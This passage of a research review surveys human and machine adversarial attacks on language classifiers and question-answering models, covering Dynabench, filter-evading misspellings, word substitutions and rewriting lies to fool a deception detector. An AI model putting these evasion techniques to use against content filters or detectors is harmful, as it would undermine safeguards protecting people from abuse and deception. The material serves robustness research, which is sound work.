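| Sentiment | 35.0% | 20 | 3 |
| Question answering | 33.7% | 36 | 2 |
| Natural language inference | 33.2% | 170 | 4 |

These rates are not comparable between tasks because the models and interfaces differed. The inference rate is also much higher than the 9.52% that Nie and colleagues reported across their three rounds, even though those rounds appear to supply nearly all of the inference examples. The two papers probably counted failed attempts differently, so a fooling rate means little unless readers know which attempts it includes.

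In the sentiment project, some writers started from a blank page, while others edited a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model. The second group made substantial edits and produced more varied language. For hate speech, the organisers trained a small team of analysts instead of using crowdworkers. For about half of the entries in later rounds, the analysts also made a minimal edit that reversed the correct label, which reduced the risk of a model learning the habits of a few writers.

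Dynabench was a response to tests that became obsolete too quickly. Models had overtaken the human score on the GLUE language tests within about a year. Meta AI said that a dynamic process "cannot saturate", because once models solve one round, writers can attack newer models in the next. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an example at about $1.00 for *Adversarial NLI*, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, and they expected costs to rise as models became harder to fool. They were betting that each example would be more valuable and that the tests would last longer.

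Kiela and colleagues also accepted that writers might produce unnatural text or concentrate on the weaknesses of one model. They recommended mixing adversarial data with ordinary data, preferably text that people had written for other reasons. They suggested having writers try to fool several models with different designs, and Dynabench's new round of inference data used two.

### Lessons from a competition

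In 2022, a workshop on adversarial data collection held a contest on Dynabench. Each team submitted 100 questions about short passages and tried to fool an extractive question-answering model as often as possible.

The winning team came from the University of Texas at Austin and included linguists and computer scientists. In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) report fooling the model on 62% of their questions, a figure the organisers had not yet validated. The team first tested a long list of linguistic strategies, only a few of which consistently worked more than half the time.

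They also tested the model with questions that the passage didn't answer. Given a passage about Stephen Austin, who colonised Texas, and a question about who won a Golden Globe in 1997, the model confidently answered "Stephen Austin". It tended to return a prominent name of the right type even when the question made no sense for the passage. The team therefore looked for passages that mentioned many people, then asked about a minor one. In other cases, they worded a question to resemble the wrong part of the passage.

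Questions about time also fooled the model when the passage allowed them. In one passage, the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. When asked where the show was on June 13, 1935, the model answered "Dixie Tabernacle", apparently because the day and month matched.

Another team of three describe a harder time in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022). By their own count, they fooled the model on 55 of their 100 questions, but Dynabench credited them with only 45 of these, mostly because of the 40% F1 threshold described earlier. When the correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", the model returned "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", which is a different film. All four words of the model's answer appear in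 the seven-word reference answer, so precision is 1, recall is 4/7 and F1 is 0.73. Dynabench therefore counted the wrong answer as correct.

Romero Diaz and colleagues exploited the model's preference for short answers. They asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot, and the model answered "South Pacific Ocean" instead of "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean". They admit that many of their successful questions were unnatural, and suggest that interfaces should also score naturalness. Kovatchev and colleagues defend unusual questions, arguing that people can understand them and might ask an automated assistant similar things.

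Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that attacks succeeded more often when several people worked together, because each had different ideas about the model. But Romero Diaz and colleagues measured the time taken and found that larger groups used more labour per success. A success took about 26 minutes for one person working alone, 46 minutes of combined labour for two people and 74 minutes for three. Two people were still slightly quicker by the clock than one. The three-person sessions are weak evidence because they produced only five successes.

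### Suggesting questions to writers

Crowdworkers have had much less success than these teams. In the experiment by Bartolo and colleagues described at the start of this section, crowdworkers fooled the model with only 1.86% of their questions. They spent about a minute on each question, whereas the winning team in the contest spent 5 to 10 minutes on a passage and could skip unpromising ones.

Bartolo and colleagues tried to help crowdworkers with a generative annotation assistant, a second model that suggests questions. The worker highlights an answer in the passage, and the assistant proposes a question that fits it. The worker can accept the question, edit it, ask for another or ignore the assistant. In some versions, the assistant suggests the answer too. (A later section covers a different aid, which proposed word substitutions to contractors.)

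The assistant could offer the questions it rated most probable, those the target model had answered worst, or those on which the target model was least confident. Some of the badly answered questions were probably flawed, but Bartolo and colleagues hoped these would give workers a better starting point.

They compared twenty versions of the process, with and without a live model, and collected 2,000 checked questions in each. They then trained a new model on each set. The table shows two versions without an assistant and two in which the assistant had learned from earlier adversarial questions and offered those that the target had answered worst. The last two columns give the new model's F1 on questions that people had written to fool RoBERTa, and on out-of-domain tests:

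| Process | Time per question | Fooling rate | F1, questions against RoBERTa | F1, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No live model, no assistant | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Live model, no assistant | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Live model, suggested questions | 63.9 s | 6.30% | 28.1 | 56.7 |
| Live model, suggested questions and answers | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 30.3 | 55.2 |

Suggesting both questions and answers made the workers faster and raised the fooling rate fivefold. The time per valid example that fooled the model fell from 81 minutes to 11. Workers did not depend entirely on the assistant, since they asked for fewer than one suggestion per question on average.

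The resulting training data improved the new model's performance on the most difficult adversarial questions but reduced it on out-of-domain tests. In all fifteen versions that combined an assistant with a live model, the out-of-domain score was lower than with a live model alone. A higher fooling rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful the data is for training. The best method seems to depend on the kind of question the new model will have to answer.

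### What became of Dynabench

*Dynatask* (2022) describes an extension that made it easier for researchers to set up their own tasks on Dynabench. Facebook then handed the platform to MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium best known for measuring the speed of machine-learning hardware. By then, Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples. The original code repository, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, directs visitors to the MLCommons version.

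MLCommons broadened the platform's purpose by using Dynabench to host DataPerf, a set of competitions that evaluate datasets and methods for improving them. It later merged the two projects into one working group, co-chaired by Max Bartolo. The group's page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, still presents Dynabench as the basis of its benchmarking and asks whether collecting data with people and models in the loop leads to faster progress. The group's goals include adapting the platform for experiments with large language models and finding sustainable funding.

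## Do people find different failures from machines?

Collecting adversarial examples from people costs more than running an attack algorithm, so it matters whether people find failures that algorithms miss. Published success rates can't answer this question, because researchers attack different models under different rules. In two experiments, researchers gave people and algorithms the same texts to edit and the same model to fool.

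### Replacing single words

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to make a RoBERTa model mislabel film reviews by replacing individual words, a task TextFooler does automatically. The model labels reviews as positive or negative with 93.8% accuracy. Workers had to preserve each review's meaning and keep it grammatical. After each change they saw the model's new prediction, and the interface highlighted the words that affected it most.

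Preserving the meaning and grammar made the task much harder. In practice rounds, workers fooled the model 80% of the time when they could write a review freely, and 86% of the time when they could replace words without regard to meaning or grammar. Under the full rules, they succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews, and academic researchers in language processing succeeded even less often.

Mozes and colleagues then ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews: TextFooler, BAE, a faster version of the genetic attack, and SememePSO, which replaces words with others that share their basic units of meaning. Other crowdworkers rated the sentiment of every altered text from 1 to 5. An edit counted as preserving the sentiment if the average rating fell on the same side of 3 as the original label.

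| Attacker | Attack success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries per valid success | Texts with added grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 92.4% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 56.5% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough rate of valid successes: 28% for people, 33% for the genetic attack, 35% for BAE, 82% for SememePSO and 92% for TextFooler. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, by Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), says that human edits in this experiment stayed valid more often than automatic ones, and an earlier section repeated that claim. The original figures contradict it for sentiment but support it for grammar, except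 in the comparison with SememePSO.

Some workers probably fooled the model by softening the review's opinion. Successful human edits moved the average sentiment rating by 1.15 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.47 for the automatic attacks.

Overall sentiment is a lenient test, however. One review complained about "one of the dullest movies" the writer had seen. A worker fooled the model by changing "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles" to "amazes". TextFooler fooled it by changing "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses the point of the sentence. Readers still gave TextFooler's version the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of the review was harsh enough. Among successful edits that kept the sentiment, human and automatic ones did not differ significantly in how natural they sounded.

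People's clearest advantage was that they needed fewer queries, but Mozes and colleagues warn that this comparison may mislead, since people can't be expected to make thousands of attempts. The count also leaves out the queries used to produce the highlighting, roughly one for every word in the review. People were also slower, averaging 111 minutes for four reviews, or about 28 minutes each, compared with seconds for TextFooler.

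### How people chose their words

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) reanalysed these edits in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, comparing those that had kept the sentiment. Automatic attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones, such as "annoying" with "galling". The original word was typically about 12 times as common as TextFooler's replacement and over 4 times as common as the genetic attack's, but less than twice as common as a human replacement. Human replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of every attack except the genetic one.

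People often replaced one emotionally loaded word with another. About 21% of their replacement words carried sentiment, about the same as for SememePSO, compared with 14% for TextFooler and 4% for BAE. People made most of their changes near the beginning and end of a review, as did TextFooler and SememePSO. Replacing highlighted words was only weakly associated with success.

People made different edits from the algorithms, but they did not fool the model on reviews where the algorithms had failed. TextFooler and SememePSO changed the model's answer on almost all of the same 170 reviews. The difference in edits may matter more for defence, since a filter for unusually rare words would probably catch fewer of the human edits.

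### Rewriting statements to fool a lie detector

Pfründer and colleagues gave both sides more freedom. Their target was a ModernBERT classifier, a recent relative of BERT, which they had trained to tell true accounts of personal events from invented ones. The true accounts came from people recalling their own experiences, and other people wrote the invented ones from short summaries of such events. The classifier correctly classified 78% of the accounts in its test set.

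In the experiment, 330 people rewrote one statement each, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model from Meta, rewrote 330 statements. The classifier had labelled every statement correctly with at least 80% confidence. People and Llama had to make a true statement look like a lie or a lie look true, while preserving the meaning, writing naturally and staying within 20 words of the original length. Both received the same instructions and up to ten attempts, with the classifier's label and confidence shown after each one.

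Pfründer and colleagues measured the damage with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true statement as more truthful than a randomly chosen invented one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The classifier's AUC was 0.86 on the unaltered test set, 0.59 after the human rewrites and 0.77 after Llama's. The real drops were larger than the differences between these figures, because the attackers received only statements that the classifier had labelled correctly and confidently, on which its AUC before the attack was necessarily 1.

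The results depended heavily on the direction of the attack:

| Attack success rate | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Making truths look like lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Making lies look like truths | 52.7% | 90.6% |

The classifier's accuracy was almost the same after both kinds of attack, at 48% for people and 46% for Llama. The AUC differed because the human rewrites scrambled the order of the scores. Llama's rewrites made the classifier label almost everything as true, but true statements still tended to score higher than invented ones. A stricter cut-off for calling a statement true could therefore recover some of the accuracy lost to Llama's rewrites, but it would help much less against the human ones.

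The classifier labelled a statement about breakfast with a niece deceptive with 84% confidence. A participant added that "this is basically how one of our usual days together goes" and replaced the enthusiastic tone with plainer wording. The classifier then labelled it truthful with 78% confidence. Llama's first attempt ended with "a perfect day to spend quality time with my niece", and the classifier still rated the statement slightly more likely to be deceptive than truthful.

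To compare strategies, Pfründer and colleagues counted features that theories of deception associate with truth or lies. According to one theory, reality monitoring, people describing a real event give more sensory and contextual detail and use fewer words about thinking. Participants raised their reality-monitoring score when making a lie look true and lowered it when making a truth look false. Llama raised the score in both cases. Two other open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, were also much better at making lies look true than at making truths look false.

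Part of Llama's success with lies came from rewriting alone. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it to paraphrase the statements, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as true. With the adversarial instruction, 53.8% passed on the first attempt. Neither instruction made more than 1% of truths look false on the first attempt.

People needed 46% more attempts than Llama (4.45 against 3.04) to reach their largest change in the classifier's confidence. Most of this difference came from making lies look true, where people needed 76% more attempts. The measure counts attempts even if the label never flips, so Llama's low figure for making truths look like lies mostly means that it failed quickly.

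Human rewrites also stayed less faithful to the original. Independent readers saw a three-sentence summary of each event and rated, from 1 to 5, how realistically a statement followed from it. Originals averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and human rewrites 3.15. Pfründer and colleagues therefore removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, nearly a quarter of those remaining after attention checks, and none of Llama's. The success rates in the table cover only what was left. (They had also removed 52 of Llama's attacks for being too short.)

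Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working idea of how lies sound, even if they can't put it into words, and suggest that training for honesty may have left language models without one. The first claim is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single classifier that was only 51% to 59% accurate on four other collections of truths and lies. People may have found quirks of that classifier rather than general signs of lying. The second claim is more speculative, and Llama 3.3 was well behind the best models by 2026.

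These rewrites are also unusual among adversarial examples because readers can't confirm their labels. People detect lies only slightly better than chance, so the label depends on whether the rewrite still describes the same events.

### Misspellings from real comments

People sometimes alter words in online comments, writing "democRATs" or "dirrrty", for example. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected over 600,000 such variants from 18 million sentences, many of them from abusive comments, and used them to build an automatic attack called ANTHRO. ANTHRO falls between human and machine attacks, because people invented the edits but an algorithm decides where to put them. Because the original writers may not have been trying to fool any model, *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of similar edits, calls such edits perturbations rather than adversarial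 examples.

ANTHRO finds the variants of a word by sound. It adapts Soundex, a system for indexing surnames that keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also treats look-alike characters as letters, such as "0" for "o", and can keep more opening letters to avoid false matches. It then discards variants that differ from the word by more than a set number of single-character edits. The attack works much like TextFooler, but replaces words with the collected variants instead of synonyms.

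Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO with TextBugger, whose rules are meant to imitate typing errors. They produced variants of five offensive words and checked which ones at least 50 Reddit commenters had used. The share was 82% for ANTHRO and 52% for TextBugger. With a longer list of words and 34 million news comments, the shares were 56% and 7%. ANTHRO had an advantage here because it took its variants from similar sources.

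Readers also preferred ANTHRO's texts. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, crowdworkers gave ANTHRO 0.82 for preserving meaning and 0.71 for looking human-written, and professional annotators gave similar scores. TextBugger might turn "garbage" into "gabrage", whereas a person is more likely to write "gaarbage", which keeps the sound.

Whether ANTHRO's natural edits were more effective depended on the model. Averaged over three tests of abusive language, TextBugger fooled BERT more often (83% to 75%), while ANTHRO fooled RoBERTa more often (85% to 79%). People use capital letters in their variants, and RoBERTa distinguishes these from lowercase letters, while the tested version of BERT ignores the difference. After Le and colleagues added a spelling corrector and other clean-up tools, ANTHRO averaged 74% across both models and TextBugger averaged 66%.

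The paper's headline success rates of about 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa come from a combined attack that could use both human misspellings and rule-made ones. Any attack benefits from more options, but the result suggests that each kind causes some failures that the other misses.

### Questions from a model that learned from people

A generator can also learn from complete human-written examples. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, trained a language model called BART on ordinary SQuAD questions and on questions that people had written to fool three models in *Beat the AI*. They then used it to produce hundreds of thousands of new questions:

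1. One model picks out stretches of a Wikipedia passage that could serve as answers.
2. BART writes a question for each answer.
3. Six question-answering models try the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is.
4. If fewer do, but at least two models agree with each other, their answer replaces the intended one. If no two agree, the question is thrown out.

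The generator's more complex questions often didn't match their intended answers. In a manual check of 30 questions, 93% were valid when BART was trained on both sources, but only 77% when it was trained on the adversarial questions alone.

Synthetic questions were a poor replacement for human-written ones as training data. A model trained on 87,598 unfiltered synthetic questions had an F1 of 44.1 on questions written to fool BERT, while a model trained on human-written questions, including adversarial ones, reached 65.3. Filtering the synthetic questions and generating more of them raised the first model's F1 to 58.7.

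Synthetic questions worked much better as a supplement to human-written ones. Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to try to fool one of four models. Workers fooled a model trained on the human-written questions 17.6% of the time. When the model had first trained on about 315,000 synthetic questions, the rate fell to 8.8%. Adding another 1.5 million synthetic questions from new passages raised it to 12.3%.

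The filter keeps a question only when existing models agree on an answer, so it tends to discard questions that all six models get wrong in different ways. This helps explain why the generator can write questions in the style of human ones for many more passages but is less likely to add a kind of difficulty that no model can handle. Bartolo and colleagues later wrote that relying on a generator without further human input limits the variety of the examples.

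### Newer language models as writers

Newer language models can write adversarial inputs without this special training, but recent tests rarely include people for comparison. In *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), language models wrote questions to stump one another. Almost all of them were better at answering than at stumping, and nearly all the top proprietary models were especially hard to stump. Although the models could ask anything, their questions mostly tested knowledge and covered few kinds of difficulty.

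Rewriting has produced better results. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) used six language models to alter 16,000 human-written texts with 36 methods, then tested the results on detectors of AI-written text. Depending on the method, between 42% and 78% of the checked rewrites fooled at least one detector. Three people judged a sample of 300 and found at least 92% fluent and faithful to the original topic. Rewrites by the same method resembled one another, but different methods changed quite different words, so the variety depended largely on having a long list of methods to assign.

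Human checks like this are still necessary. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) notes that automatic measures of meaning agree poorly with people's judgements of adversarial examples, and has two linguists compare its rewrites with those of older attacks.

### Combining people and algorithms

An algorithm can test many replacements quickly, and a person can reject the ones that make no sense. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) describes an interface that combines these abilities. In one mode, an automatic attack identifies important words and suggests replacements, and the person picks one or types something else. In another, the person edits freely while the interface highlights the most important words. The other two modes are fully manual and fully automatic.

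In one example, an automatic attack changed "Pabst Blue Ribbon beer" to "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer" in a positive film review. The new phrase fooled the classifier but made no sense. A person used the same weak spot and wrote "Pabst cheap beer", which the classifier got wrong with almost as much confidence.

You and Lowd tested the system themselves and produced 532 examples. Manual attacks succeeded least often, while assisted attacks succeeded almost as often as automatic ones and read better. The evidence is weak because the two researchers rated their own work and had not yet run the planned study with outside participants.

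Suggestions from a model can also help people who have no live model to fool. In further versions of the previous section's question-writing experiment, crowdworkers without a live model used an assistant that suggested questions a model had answered badly. The error rate on their questions was 4.02%, more than twice the rate for workers who faced a live model without an assistant. Yet a model trained on the live-model group's data scored 4.5 F1 points higher on out-of-domain tests.

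### Are people more accurate, efficient or varied?

In both direct comparisons, people strayed further from the original text than the best automatic attacker did, although they were instructed not to. The experiments therefore don't support the claim that people naturally write more valid adversarial examples than machines do. Human-written datasets have reliable labels mainly because verifiers check the examples, and they could check a machine's output just as well.

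People need few queries, which matters to someone who will lose an account after several blocked posts, but they take far more time than an algorithm. Their advantage in queries may not last, since Llama 3.3 needed fewer attempts than people did.

The most plausible advantage people have over machines is that their attacks are more varied. Unlike Llama, people changed their strategy when the goal changed, and their misspellings included forms that fixed rules missed. But both direct comparisons had people edit existing texts, so they did not test the freedom to write new ones, which is supposed to make human-written examples valuable. A fairer test than any of these experiments would have people and a strong language model write new inputs against the same target, with the same verifiers and budget, and then compare the kinds of error they found.

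## Does training on human-written adversarial examples make models more robust?

Researchers who pay people to fool a model usually hope to train a better model on the results. Their argument has four steps:

1. Models rely partly on shallow patterns. A filter for offensive language, for example, may react mainly to swear words.
2. People who can see a model's answers work out its patterns and write examples that break them.
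3. A model trained on those examples stops relying on the patterns.
4. The model therefore also improves on inputs that nobody wrote to fool it.

Training on human-written adversarial examples could make a model better at trick questions but worse at plain ones, which matter most to anyone whose users aren't trying to break the system. Even Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, wrote that having a model in the loop is obviously useful for evaluation but that its value for training is "less clear".

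### Shallow patterns and the examples that break them

Models can often use shortcuts to answer ordinary test questions. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues analysed 100 SQuAD questions and found that for 57% of them, the passage gave the answer in almost the same words as the question. A model can get many of these right by looking for the sentence that best matches the question.

Newer language models also take shortcuts. According to *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), they associate certain sentence structures with certain topics and lose accuracy when that pairing changes. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 4 because the researchers couldn't confirm what data those models were trained on. The study did not include reasoning models.

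There is good evidence that people write differently when they have a model to beat. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers for messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. One group saw no model. The other had to get its messages past a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Annotators then examined 100 messages from each group without knowing which group had written them:

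| Share of messages with | No model | Model in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| A need for world knowledge | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

One message used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which is insulting as a whole but contains no insulting words, so a filter that looks for bad words would miss it.

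Questions change in a similar way. In *Beat the AI*, the share of questions whose answer appeared almost word for word fell from 57% in SQuAD to 8% when people wrote questions to fool BiDAF, a question-answering network that predates BERT. More of the new questions required outside knowledge or combining facts from several sentences.

But writers also introduce their own patterns, so models could replace an old shortcut with a new one. In the Dynabench hate speech project, described in *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), some writers filled in templates, repeating one insulting sentence with a different group's name each time. They did this partly to cover many groups and partly to exploit a weakness as often as possible. The repetition made the sentences easy for the next model to classify, so Vidgen and colleagues banned templates. They also found that accuracy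 dropped substantially when they tested a model on writers whose work was not in its training data. In *Adversarial NLI*, as described earlier, a model that saw only the hypotheses did almost as well on the later rounds as one that also read the premises.

### Training filters for offensive language

Dinan and colleagues collected three rounds of 1,000 adversarial messages and retrained the classifier after each round. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 standard messages from people who saw no model. They added nine harmless chat messages for every offensive message in each set, and also trained on the Wikipedia comments.

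The classifier became much harder to fool. Workers could score up to five points at a time, with two tries at each point. They averaged 4.56 points against the original classifier, 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. Workers had to fool both the original classifier and a newer one in the later rounds, but this explains very little of the decline, because the original caught only about 2% of the messages that the newer one missed in the second round and 4% in the third.

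The table gives F1 for the offensive class after all three rounds:

| Test | Wikipedia comments only | Plus standard messages | Plus adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial messages | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

The original classifier's score of 0.0 is by design, since every adversarial message had fooled it. Training on standard messages raised scores on the adversarial test considerably, but training on the same number of adversarial messages raised them much more. The gap was widest on the third round's messages, where the score was 13.7 after standard training and 59.9 after adversarial training.

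The adversarial data also hurt performance on the original task more. F1 on Wikipedia comments fell by about 5 points because the classifier's precision dropped from 85% to 71%. Out of every 100 comments it flagged, about 29 were now harmless, compared with 15 before. Its recall rose from 82% to 86%, so it caught slightly more of the offensive comments.

These false alarms probably arose in part because workers looked only for offensive messages that the classifier would pass, not for harmless ones that it would flag. The training data therefore included thousands of insults without obvious bad words, but no harmless text that someone had chosen because it looked offensive.

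Vidgen and colleagues had 20 trained annotators try to get hateful text labelled harmless and harmless text labelled hateful. The annotators wrote about 41,000 entries over four rounds, and the share that fooled the current model fell from 54.7% to 27.7%. Vidgen and colleagues then tested the models on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short examples that covers 18 forms of hate and 11 kinds of harmless text that resemble it. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. A model with only one round of new data labelled 91% of the hateful examples correctly but only 67% of the harmless ones, while the final model got 95% and 93% right.

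This is encouraging, because HateCheck's examples came from a review of earlier research and interviews with staff of non-profit groups, not from attempts to fool these models. But the test was not fully independent, because Vidgen and colleagues gave the writers a list of known weaknesses in hate speech models in the second round, and HateCheck tests for similar ones. They also had no comparison group writing the same number of entries without a model. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from skilled writers and careful checking, or from the minimal edits that made up about half of the later rounds.

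The mix of training data seems to matter. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes about 11,000 adversarial examples for detecting hate speech in German, collected in four rounds using different methods. When the amount of data was equal, the examples people wrote by hand were more effective, but combining rounds gave more consistent improvements.

*Hatemoji* (2021) extended the English project to hateful messages with emoji. The existing model had an F1 of only 0.49 on the new emoji tests. Adding the emoji data to training barely changed scores on the earlier text-only tests, which were 0.84 with it and 0.85 without it. Those tests were also adversarial, so they don't measure whether the models mistakenly flagged ordinary comments more often.

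### Questions written against stronger models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues tested whether the strength of the model in the loop affects what later models learn. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and kept only questions the model got wrong. Workers fooled BiDAF on 59.4% of their attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%.

They then trained new models on 10,000 questions from each set. The comparison group trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of passages could explain a difference. The table shows F1 for RoBERTa. The last column is a test on Natural Questions, which consists of questions that people had typed into Google:

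| Training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training on questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model than RoBERTa, gave a score of 39.9 on the questions written to fool RoBERTa, almost as high as the 41.0 from training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. Adversarial data can therefore stay useful after the model in the loop is out of date. The result also suggests that the writers found difficulties that many models share, not only the quirks of one.

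Some of the original failures were due to chance, however. Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same SQuAD data from different random starting points. The retrained versions averaged an F1 of 26.7 on the questions written to fool the original, which had scored 5.9. A later model's score on these questions should therefore be compared with 26.7 rather than zero.

BiDAF did not learn from the adversarial questions. After training on the questions written against it, its F1 on similar questions was 11.6, lower than the 15.7 it scored after training on SQuAD. Its F1 on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to 20.9. So the third step of the argument holds only for models that can learn what the new examples require.

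As the first column of the table shows, RoBERTa did worse on SQuAD's ordinary questions when the model in the loop was stronger. On Natural Questions, training on data collected with the weakest model gave a score 4 points higher than training on SQuAD, but this advantage shrank with stronger models and became a small loss with the strongest. Bartolo and colleagues explain that strong models answer most straightforward questions correctly, so people have to write unusual ones to fool them. Another possible explanation they mention is that RoBERTa may be poorly equipped to learn from data designed to defeat it, and a stronger model might learn more.

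The drop in SQuAD score disappeared when the training data also included ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on the full set of about 87,600 questions, and 86.5 after training on those plus the 10,000 written against RoBERTa. Its score on questions written against RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 45.9. Nobody tested adding 10,000 new standard questions instead, so the result can't show which kind is more useful to add.

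There is also some direct evidence that this data makes models rely less on matching words between the question and the passage, a habit that Jia and Liang exploited by adding distracting sentences to passages. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues report that BERT's F1 on such passages rose from 73.7 to 80.1 when they added the *Beat the AI* questions to its SQuAD training, although nobody had written those questions with distracting sentences in mind. RoBERTa, which was more resistant to begin with, improved only from 82.4 to 83.4. Part of BERT's gain was probably general improvement, since its score on ordinary SQuAD questions also rose by 3 points.

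### A randomised comparison

The SQuAD questions in *Beat the AI* came from an earlier project with different workers, who may have written differently for reasons unrelated to the model in the loop. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, avoided this problem by assigning workers to groups at random. One group tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA (a model of similar size), and a third saw no model.

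The 741 question writers worked from the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions for each passage they saw. The base pay was $0.75 per passage. Workers facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so fooling it with all five doubled their pay. Each group produced about 50,000 questions, and the study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

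Kaushik and colleagues also wanted to know whether it matters that a question succeeds in fooling the model, or only that the writer tries. They took every passage on which somebody had fooled BERT and built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If two of a passage's five questions had fooled BERT, for instance, the sets contained:

- those two questions
- two questions chosen at random from the five, whether or not they had fooled BERT
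- two questions chosen at random from those by the group without a model

They trained new models on each set, ten times over, and tested them on two kinds of data. The first was the *Beat the AI* questions, which other people had written to fool other models. The second was a group of twelve out-of-domain datasets called MRQA, which draws on sources such as biomedical articles, news and school exams. Averaging their exact-match scores within each group gives:

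| Training questions | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, MRQA | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.7 | 33.2 | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial, random sample | 19.5 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 38.0 |

Training on adversarial data clearly improved RoBERTa's scores on the three adversarial tests. With questions that had fooled BERT, the gains were 6.2 to 9.3 points according to the paper's text, but 6.3 to 10.2 according to its table. ELECTRA, however, did no better on these tests when trained on questions written to fool it than when trained on standard questions.

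On MRQA, models generally scored higher when trained on standard data. BERT did better on all twelve datasets after training on standard questions than after training on questions that had fooled BERT. The difference was statistically significant on nine datasets and exceeded 10 points on six of those. RoBERTa's results included an exception on DROP, a dataset that tests numerical reasoning, where it scored 38.1 after training on a random sample of adversarial questions and 24.4 after training on standard ones. DROP's creators had also used a model in the loop, so this fits the pattern that adversarial training helps most on adversarial tests.

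Models trained on the questions that had fooled BERT did worse than models trained on a random sample of questions from the same writers. On MRQA, the difference was about 7 points for BERT and 5 for RoBERTa. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Discarding the failed attempts, as *Beat the AI* did, could therefore waste useful data.

Wrong labels may explain part of this, because selecting questions that fooled the model also selects some where the writer highlighted the wrong answer. Kaushik and colleagues had only about a fifth of the questions checked, although they discarded all the work of anyone who failed the check too often.

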